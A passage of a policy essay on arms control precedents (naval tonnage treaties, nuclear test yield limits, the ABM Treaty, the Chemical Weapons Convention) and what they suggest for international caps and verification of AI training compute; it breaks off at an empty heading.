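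Britain, France and the United States signed a third treaty in March 1936. It set no national totals, but it kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14. The calibre limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused the lower figure, and Japan did. Each party also had to disclose its plans to the others and wait at least four months before laying a keel.

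The treaty's "escalator clause" let any party exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them. The party first had to announce its reasons and consult the others for three months. An earlier version of the clause, in the 1930 treaty, applied to the totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

The clause soon came into use. In February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about persistent reports that it was building oversized ships, and Japan refused to give details. Three months earlier, it had started building the battleship *Yamato*, designed to displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns. On 8 March, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull still had no "completely convincing evidence". In a telegram to London, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938), he based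 the American case on Japan's refusal to provide information. On 30 June, the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the British naval minister, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which the three could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain intended to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being.

### A pause in training

The halt on building battleships corresponds to a pause in new large training runs, the 35,000-ton limit to a cap on the computation in a single run, and the tonnage totals to a ceiling on the computing capacity each country may hold. Modernising existing ships corresponds to post-training existing models, and building cruisers corresponds to training models just below the cap. These parallels are close enough to predict where an AI agreement would come under pressure, but the timing is very different.

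A battleship took several years to build. Britain laid down the *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the halt ended, and the ship joined the fleet late in 1940. The halt protected its members for nearly four years after it expired, because nobody could quickly produce the ships it had prevented. A training run can take a few months or less. A developer with chips and data ready could therefore recover from a pause within months, and a state that secretly left an agreement might finish a run before the others noticed.

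Warships wear out, so without replacements every fleet slowly declined, but an AI model trained before a pause would work just as well ten years later. Chips do fail and become outdated, so the tonnage totals, with their rules on age and replacement, are a better precedent for limits on hardware than for limits on training.

AI methods would keep improving during a pause. Naval engineers also designed better engines and armour during the halt, but a navy had to build or rebuild a ship to get much use from them. AI researchers can test new methods in small runs that a pause would permit. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of capability every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a developer would need one thirty-second of the original amount after five years. A fixed cap would then allow models that it had once ruled out, and the first large run after the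 pause could bring a sudden jump in capability. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly, whereas the 35,000-ton limit stayed useful for sixteen years.

The cap on a run would also need a more careful definition than the limit on a ship. A developer can stop a run just below the cap and start another from the same weights, whereas nobody could combine two battleships into one of 70,000 tons. The cap would have to cover all the computation used to produce a set of weights, across all runs. The parties would also have to define which computation counts, just as the naval treaties excluded fuel from a ship's weight. If they counted only the computation that changes the weights, they would miss most of the computation used in reinforcement learning for a model such as Beam.

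### Post-training and the models below the cap

The 3,000-ton allowance suggests a rule for post-training that limits the amount of computation and lists the permitted purposes. Developers have good reasons to alter a model during a pause, such as correcting dangerous behaviour, much as navies had good reasons to protect old ships against torpedoes.

The limit on purpose would be harder to apply to models. An inspector can tell a torpedo bulge from a larger gun, but a post-training run that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful for an attack. The limit on amount would work better, at least against the largest upgrades. An allowance of a tenth of the original computation would have ruled out most of Beam's reinforcement learning. But the naval allowance relied on a physical limit to how much 3,000 tons of steel can improve a ship. No such physical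 relation links the computation spent on post-training to the capability gained, and some changes that take little computation may add a great deal of capability. Under the reporting duty of 1936, the other parties would at least learn that a model had changed.

The parties would also have to decide what happens to a training run that the pause interrupts. Its latest weights are an unfinished but usable model, and a developer could repurpose them more easily than the American navy converted the *Lexington* into a carrier. The developer could then use the chips reserved for the cancelled run for many smaller ones.

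Many of those runs would probably end up just below the cap, as the cruisers did. AI developers would have a stronger incentive to do this than navies had. A cruiser with 8-inch guns had little chance against a battleship, but a model trained slightly below the cap may come close to one above it if its operator spends more computation on each answer. Limits on the number of such models, or on the total computation available, would make this harder. The naval powers needed eight years and one failed conference to add comparable limits for cruisers. Battleship development largely stood still during that time, whereas AI would change greatly over a similar period.

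Japan's later cruisers show how a permitted design can leave room for conversion to a forbidden one. Under the 1930 limits, Japan built the four *Mogami*-class ships with 6.1-inch guns, which kept them out of the heavy category. At the end of the 1930s, after the treaty had ended, Japan replaced these guns with 8-inch ones. A developer could likewise keep a model below the cap while preparing it for a large post-training run as soon as the agreement ended.

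### Ratios, outsiders and evidence

A national ceiling on computing capacity would bring back the naval treaties' dispute over ratios. Any set of national totals ranks the countries, and Japan accepted its ranking in 1922 but saw it as an insult by 1934. A cap on the size of a single training run would treat every country alike, as did the treaties' qualitative limits on the size and guns of each ship. That may be why those limits were all that Britain, France and the United States could save in 1936. A cap on runs would still favour whoever was ahead, because the leader would keep the models it already had, just as Britain kept *Hood*, which was larger than any ship its rivals could legally build.

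An escalator clause could make an AI agreement easier to join, since members would not have to keep to its limits while an outsider exceeded them. The 1936 version would be too slow without changes. The training run in the example takes three months, which is as long as the clause's consultation period and most of the four months' notice required before laying a keel. Members would need to hear about a large run while the developer was still assembling the chips.

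They would also need better evidence than Hull had. Many people could see warships being built in shipyards, and the world knew that Japan was building something, but foreign governments did not know how large the ships were, and the treaty limited size. Data centres pose the same problem in a worse form, because satellite images may reveal the building and its power supply but not how much of the computing goes into one model. Hull responded by treating a refusal to provide information as a danger in itself. The escalator clause did not clearly support him, since it referred only to actual ships, so the drafters of a similar clause for AI would do well to make such a refusal an explicit trigger.

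## Can a treaty limit the development of a weapon before it exists?

The naval treaties limited ships that every major navy already knew how to build. Some nuclear agreements apply earlier, while designers are still finding out whether a new weapon works. They restrict tests because designers use them to find errors in their calculations.

A limit on tests works mainly by denying governments confidence in a new weapon, though it does not make the weapon impossible. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, because its physicists trusted the simple mechanism. Later warheads were lighter and far more complicated, and few governments would rely on an untested design.

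### The 150-kiloton limit

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tested only underground. On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each weapon test to a yield of 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual explosions for purposes such as excavation, so that neither side could disguise a weapon test as a construction project. Since designers can't predict a yield exactly, both treaties allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

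Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that diplomats drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with a blank where the limit on explosive yield would go. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) point out in *The Politics of Verification* that foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. They conclude that the Americans most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with their weapons programme.

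The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976. Before then, the United States tested prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, later testified that these tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads, and that his colleagues assumed the Soviets had done the same. Sykes and Wiggins (1986), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976*, found six Soviet explosions near 500 kilotons before the limit began and judged that several were tests of warheads for major strategic systems.

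Experts disagree about how much the treaty then limited warhead development. Sykes, in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, argued that compliance had restrained Soviet warhead development. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, observed that the test treaties had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs. Both can be true, because the treaty limited the size of tests and not their number. Between 1976 and 1990 the two countries carried out about 500 underground explosions. The forbidden tests also lost some of their value over those years, because designers got better at extrapolating from small explosions to large ones and more accurate missiles made large warheads less important.

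### How a tremor becomes a yield

Neither country had observers at the other's test site, so each relied on seismology. An underground explosion sends out compression waves, called P waves, that distant stations can record. Seismologists measure the height A of the largest early wave and the duration T of one cycle, then apply a correction C for distance:

magnitude = log₁₀(A ÷ T) + C.

Seismologists average the magnitude over many stations. An increase of one unit means waves ten times as high. To convert the magnitude into a yield, they need a second formula, fitted to explosions of known size.

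The Americans had fitted theirs to their own tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan.

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a formula for each site, with the yield W in kilotons:

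- Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀ W
- Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀ W

Suppose the stations all measure a magnitude of 5.7. The Nevada formula gives log₁₀ W = (5.7 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 = 2.13, a yield of about 134 kilotons. The Kazakhstan formula gives (5.7 − 4.45) ÷ 0.77 = 1.62, or about 42 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet test in Kazakhstan would overstate its yield by a factor of about three.

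The error mattered most near the limit. A magnitude of 6.1 in Kazakhstan corresponds to a legal test of 139 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gives 392. The 392 figure is rough because the formula is meant for yields below 150 kilotons.

In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the US Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission suggested stating the limit as a seismic magnitude of 5.8, which would have removed the need to convert magnitudes into yields. The agencies asked for equal limits in the same document, but by later formulas a magnitude of 5.8 would have allowed the Americans about 175 kilotons in Nevada and the Soviets 57 in Kazakhstan.

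### Accusations and a joint experiment

American officials had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. Yet soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 its scientific advisers accepted that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because they did not want to underestimate any Soviet test. Going by the two published formulas, half the correction would still put a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan at about 250 kilotons.

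During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also stressed the random error in the measurements, which they described as a factor of two. With that error, 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be 150 or smaller, and is about as likely to appear larger than 600. A government that wants to cheat cannot control whether random error makes a test look smaller or larger, and each further test adds to its risk of being caught.

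The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates of yield above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put a similar number of American tests above it. Because the estimates have some error, about half the tests a country conducts right at the limit will appear slightly too large, so the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

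Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with its own seismic project in the Soviet Union. But a senior Pentagon official said much the same after leaving office in 1988. The disagreement was also partly genuine. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, seismologists widely accepted a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the sites only after studies of another type of seismic wave, which the hot rock affects less.

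The Reagan administration preferred to measure yield with CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried the method together, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September, with scientists from both countries at each site. After the second explosion, the White House claimed in a statement that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

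CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been a violation. The news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, put it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The experiments also confirmed the seismologists' estimate of the difference between the sites.

A new protocol in 1990 let each country make on-site measurements of the other's tests of 50 kilotons or more and record them at three seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

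### Explosions of any size

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, so it needs no yield formula. In practice it still has a threshold, because a very small explosion can look like an earthquake or a mining blast. To monitor the treaty, its members are building a network of about 300 stations that detect waves in the ground, water and air, as well as airborne traces of a test.

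Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nuclear testing has mostly stopped anyway. Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. American laboratories maintain their warheads with computer simulations and with experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, so they can still learn some things about nuclear weapons in ways the treaty permits.

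### Missile defence and the laboratory

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a protocol to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 3 July 1974, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The 1972 treaty limited deployment and barred both countries from developing or testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when a component, even a rough working model, left the laboratory for field testing. Everything before that remained legal. The negotiators drew the line there largely because foreign intelligence could observe an interceptor or a radar at a test range but not an experiment indoors, so neither side could have verified a ban on laboratory research.

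In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. To develop such weapons, engineers would eventually have to cross the line between laboratory research and field testing. In October 1985 the administration announced a new interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, based on work by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser.

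Sofaer relied on the treaty's definition of a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. He argued that the ban on development covered only these older technologies. A separate statement attached to the treaty dealt with defences based on "other physical principles", and he read it as restricting only their deployment. Smith and other critics answered that "currently" introduced examples and did not narrow the ban. They added that the Senate had approved the treaty on the stricter reading.

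The dispute helped prevent an agreement at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept its missile defence programme in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and rejected Sofaer's reading. Congress then withheld money for tests that the stricter reading would not allow. The Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. Congress's control over spending probably did more than the treaty's wording to keep testing within the stricter limits.

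### A cap on FLOP

A cap on the computation in a training run would work much like the 150-kiloton limit. Nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, so the parties would limit computation, because capability tends to rise with it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that computation suits this purpose because it is objective and developers can estimate it before a run. In one respect, computation suits a treaty better than yield does, because a developer can stop a run at the limit, whereas a bomb designer learns the exact yield only after the explosion.

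The cap would also restrict what developers can build, not just what they can learn. A weapons laboratory that can extrapolate from small explosions can build a large warhead without testing it at full yield. AI developers can predict the performance of a large run by fitting curves to small ones, but to get the model they would have to carry out the forbidden run.

A delay like the one between 1974 and 1976 would therefore be costly. Developers could finish several large runs before the cap took effect.

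Foreign governments could also repeat the Nevada mistake. An analyst who estimates the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use has to make assumptions about how efficient the chips are and how well the software uses them. A formula that works for American data centres might be badly wrong for Chinese ones. The 1988 remedy might help here too, if each side let the other observe a training run of known size.

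The main weakness of a FLOP cap is that it would allow more capable models as AI methods improved, whereas a kiloton is always the same amount of energy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training computation every nine months. Ho and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, which makes a large difference after a few years.

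| Computation needed halves every | Reduction after one year | Reduction after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 27 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times |

If the computation needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold each year, a fixed cap would after three years permit capabilities that once took about 27 times as much computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in the earlier example would be nine times the limit when the ban began. Two years later, a developer could legally train an equally capable model, because it would take only about a ninth of the computation.

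To prevent this, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. A little over a year later, the cap would fall to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the proposal requires no monitoring. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem, and their draft restricts some AI research as well as training.

The true rate under a treaty could be well outside this range. In a 2025 study, Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the usual estimate of these gains. They traced most of the estimate to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Progress in small models had therefore been much slower than the usual figures suggest. This is encouraging for a cap, because a cap would keep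 everyone to smaller runs.

The historical estimates also come from years when developers could test ideas on ever larger clusters, which a cap would prevent. But existing models could speed up the research by doing part of it, and most of the estimates leave out improvements in post-training.

The missile defence negotiators could leave laboratory research unrestricted because a defence could not protect anyone until it left the laboratory. In AI, a small, legal experiment can improve the next full-sized run, so an agreement that left all research unrestricted would allow work that undermines its own limit. If the agreement defined training by the methods of 2026, a government could also use an argument like Sofaer's to claim later that a new way of improving models fell outside it.

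In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests updating a compute threshold as algorithms improve. The parties could agree in advance to divide the cap by three every year. If the computation needed for a given capability halved only every fourteen months, the cap would be about 4.5 times too strict after three years. If it halved every five months, the cap would be about 5.4 times too loose. A fixed cap would be about 6 times too loose in the slow case and 147 times too loose in the fast case, so the schedule would be closer in both.

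A falling cap on AI training would still become harder to enforce. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed lowering the limit on nuclear tests in stages, as better seismology made smaller explosions measurable. An AI cap would have to fall as algorithms improved, even if monitoring had not kept up, and smaller training runs need fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

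## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention cap production without closing the chemical industry?

Ordinary factories make and use poisonous chemicals every day, which is one reason diplomats in the 1920s gave up on limiting the production of gas and settled for the Geneva Protocol's ban on use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, does limit production. It caps the most dangerous chemicals at one tonne per country. Industry may make the others in any quantity for peaceful purposes, but above certain amounts it has to report its production and admit inspectors. A clause that permits civilian activity with an otherwise restricted material is called a peaceful-use carve-out, and this convention has the most detailed one in chemical or biological arms control.

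### Purpose and quantity

The convention defines chemical weapons very broadly in Article II, which is published on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the inspections. A chemical is toxic if its action on living bodies can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

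The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling a rocket.

The condition on quantity makes it harder to lie about purpose. An army that tests gas masks needs a little nerve agent, but it could not explain ten tonnes that way. Because the criterion names no chemicals, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

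Inspectors cannot check every chemical, so the convention has three lists, called schedules, to direct their work. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define what a chemical weapon is, so an unlisted toxic chemical is still a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

The annex sorts chemicals by danger and by civilian demand. Schedule 1 lists chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that armies have used as weapons or easily could, and that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 lists dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in bulk. One is phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

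### One tonne per country

The cap applies only to Schedule 1 chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VI* allows a state to have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts it can justify. The state may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year, counting production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks.

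A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must make most of them at a single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines must run in batches rather than continuously.

The vessel limits guard against breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to a forbidden capability. Nerve agent weighs about a kilogram per litre, so 500 litres weigh roughly half a tonne, and a real batch would yield less because other substances take up some of the space. A government that wanted 1,000 tonnes, for example, would have to fill every vessel at least 2,000 times at a site that inspectors visit and monitor with instruments.

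Smaller producers have more freedom. One other facility in each country may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. With the government's approval, any number of others may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for these civilian purposes do not have to declare anything to the OPCW or admit its inspectors.

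Suppose a country starts the year with 350 kilograms of Schedule 1 chemicals and then acquires the following:

| Source | Amount acquired | What the OPCW receives |
|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | 620 kg | Declarations and inspections |
| Protective facility | 10 kg | Declarations and inspections |
| Four pharmaceutical facilities, 9 kg each | 36 kg | Declarations and inspections |
| Forty laboratories, 50 g each | 2 kg | Nothing from the laboratories |
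| Import from another member | 32 kg | Notice from both countries 30 days ahead |
| Total | 700 kg | |

The country is 300 kilograms below the limit on yearly acquisition. But if it used none of these chemicals, it would end the year with 1,050 kilograms, 50 more than it may hold. It would have to use up, destroy or export at least 50 kilograms before the last delivery. Even if it used its entire stock, it could acquire at most another 300 kilograms that year.

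The limit on holdings prevents a government from storing a tonne every year until it has an arsenal. Without the yearly limit on production, though, the government could still keep a large production line running, as long as it got rid of each tonne before making the next.

The small laboratories are a gap, but one too small to matter for an arsenal, because a government would need more than 10,000 of them to make a tonne in a year. The gap matters more for assassination, which takes far less than 100 grams. Some governments close it themselves. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, anyone in Britain who makes or possesses a Schedule 1 chemical must have a licence.

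The OPCW gets much of its warning from states' declarations. At least 180 days before a new facility starts operating, the state must submit a description of it, including diagrams and an equipment list. Each year the state also reports what the facility made and used, the most it stored at any time, and what it expects to make the next year. Inspectors can then compare the plans with the results.

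### Reports without a cap

The convention sets no maximum for the other chemicals. Its thresholds for them determine only when a company must declare its activity and when inspectors may visit. These thresholds appear in the same site's *Verification Annex, Part VII* and *Verification Annex, Part VIII*, and in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*.

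| Chemical | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

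The amounts are yearly. Most apply to a single plant, but those in the last row apply to a whole site. A Schedule 3 site reports its production in bands, and the highest band is "above 100,000 tonnes". One site may therefore legally make more than 100,000 times as much phosgene as an entire country may make of all Schedule 1 chemicals together.

Inspections are also lighter for chemicals made in larger commercial volumes. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors give 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours and have a right to the records they need to check for diversion. At a Schedule 3 site, they give 120 hours' notice, stay for up to 24 hours and see the records only if the host government agrees.

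The treaty also limits how often inspectors come. Each year a country receives at most 20 inspections of its Schedule 3 sites and its plants for unlisted chemicals combined. Countries with fewer than 340 such sites have a lower limit of three inspections plus one for every 20 sites. In a country with 1,000 sites, at most 2 per cent could be inspected each year, so an average site could wait 50 years. The OPCW picks sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what each plant does, so no company can rule out an inspection.

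Inspectors also visit factories that make nothing on any list, because these plants have versatile equipment that could make other chemicals, according to UK government guidance (2016). They look above all for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. The inspections check the declarations and also protect the one-tonne cap, because a cap on a single declared facility would mean little if a government could use an uninspected pesticide factory instead.

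Each government also reports national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, including its trade with every other country. The OPCW can then check one member's recorded exports against another's recorded imports without inspecting a site.

### The nerve agents that were not on the list

The convention's lists did not change for its first 23 years, although people had long talked about a family of Soviet nerve agents known as novichoks. The OPCW's scientific advisers discussed these agents in 2011 (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). The published formulas contradicted each other, and nobody outside the Soviet programme could confirm which were real.

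On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The same chemical killed a person in nearby Amesbury that summer. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Under the general purpose criterion, the attack was a use of chemical weapons whether or not the chemical was on a list. But until members added novichoks to Schedule 1, states had no duty to declare these agents as Schedule 1 chemicals or count them towards the one-tonne limit.

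In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of molecules to Schedule 1. The families cover about 300 billion possible structures, not counting ring-shaped variants. Russia objected that many of these might not be very toxic. Its own proposal covered only seven molecules of the same two kinds, along with some other groups of chemicals. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February, largely because one of the groups Russia proposed did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

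Members then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so the matter went to the full conference. Russia dropped the disputed group, and the members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The decision on the Russian proposal is the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

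That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok, which combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and wants members to reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

The Navalny case also shows how little the criterion achieves when a suspected state does not cooperate. Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The 45 members could have asked for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but at the time they only repeated their questions. By then an inspection might have found little, and Kelle doubts that it could have proved who was responsible.

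### Chlorine and the hidden bombs

Chlorine is on none of the convention's three schedules because it is too common. Waterworks, for example, use it to disinfect drinking water. It is also not an organic chemical, so a plant that makes only chlorine does not have to declare any amount. Yet chlorine has been used as a weapon, by Germany at Ypres and a century later by the Syrian air force, which dropped it on towns.

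OPCW investigators have attributed several of these attacks. EEAS's *Syria* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, summarises their latest finding that there are reasonable grounds to believe a military helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name. An attack on Saraqeb in February 2018 affected 12 people, according to the BBC's *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds*. The investigators used witnesses, samples, images and remains of the cylinders. No production threshold would have stopped these attacks, because any country with waterworks has enough chlorine for them.

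Syria joined the convention in 2013, and in 2021 it became the first member to lose its voting rights for using gas. By then it had also used sarin, a Schedule 1 nerve agent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* reports a finding that Syrian aircraft dropped both sarin and chlorine on a village in March 2017, more than three years after the government promised to give up its chemical weapons.

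The record on declared stockpiles is much better. The UK government's 2025 *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* notes that the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all declared stocks. Countries that had kept gas for decades as a deterrent gave it up under inspection, which the Geneva Protocol had never required.

A country's declaration can be incomplete. Syria's former government listed 26 sites, but the OPCW has reason to suspect about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government opened the country to inspectors, who announced in May 2026 that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014,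 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could find the undeclared bombs only after the government changed. Under the convention, inspectors are good at measuring what a state shows them, but the process has worked slowly against a state that hides weapons and accepts the diplomatic consequences.

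### Tiers for training runs

Large training runs are well suited to a tiered system because they are few, they take weeks or months, and developers can estimate the computation before starting. An agreement could leave small runs alone, require reports above one threshold and inspections above a higher one, and apply any cap only to the largest runs. Several draft AI treaties already use such tiers.

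Schedule 2's threshold for inspection is always ten times its threshold for declaration, so the OPCW usually learns of a growing plant well before it has to inspect it. If an AI agreement required reports above 10²⁴ FLOP and inspections above 10²⁵, the run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example would require a report but no inspection, and the inspectors would know which developer was close to the inspection threshold.

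But the thresholds would need regular revision, just as a fixed cap would. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, as in the earlier example, then in about 25 months a developer could train a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today without even filing a report.

The Convention's tiers depend on both the danger of a chemical and its quantity, while a FLOP threshold depends only on the amount of computation. An AI agreement could also account for danger by setting a lower threshold for models trained on especially dangerous material, such as data on how changes to a virus affect its spread. But as with novichoks, a narrow list of covered methods or data would be easy to evade, and a broad one would include a lot of harmless research.

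Whichever they chose, the parties could not take 27 months to amend the list. Even without the objections, the novichok additions would have taken about a year to go from proposal to taking effect, long enough for several three-month training runs. A standing technical body authorized to change thresholds within weeks would suit AI better, though governments might hesitate to give up that much control.

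The one-tonne rule suggests that a limit on training should come with a limit on something the parties hold. If an agreement only capped the computation a country could use for training each year, the country could still accumulate models. The second limit would have to apply to chips rather than model weights, because nobody can reliably count the copies of a file.

The schedules are also relevant to the choice between limiting training and limiting inference. Plants have to report how much of a Schedule 2 chemical they consume, but for Schedule 3 they report only production. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, so a plant's customers don't each have to report how they used it. An AI agreement could similarly cover developers and large data centres without requiring every user to report. It would miss some harmful uses, just as the schedules miss chlorine, because a small or old model may be all an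 attacker needs.

A general purpose criterion could in principle cover those uses by treating any model as a forbidden weapon if its operator intended it for a forbidden purpose. But the criterion works for chemicals partly because a large quantity can reveal the owner's purpose. Ten tonnes of nerve agent have no innocent explanation, whereas a company with ten times the computing capacity of its rivals can say that it expects more customers, and it may well be right. AI inspectors would have to rely much more on evidence of intention, which is harder to assess than quantity.

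### A cap on a product that people buy

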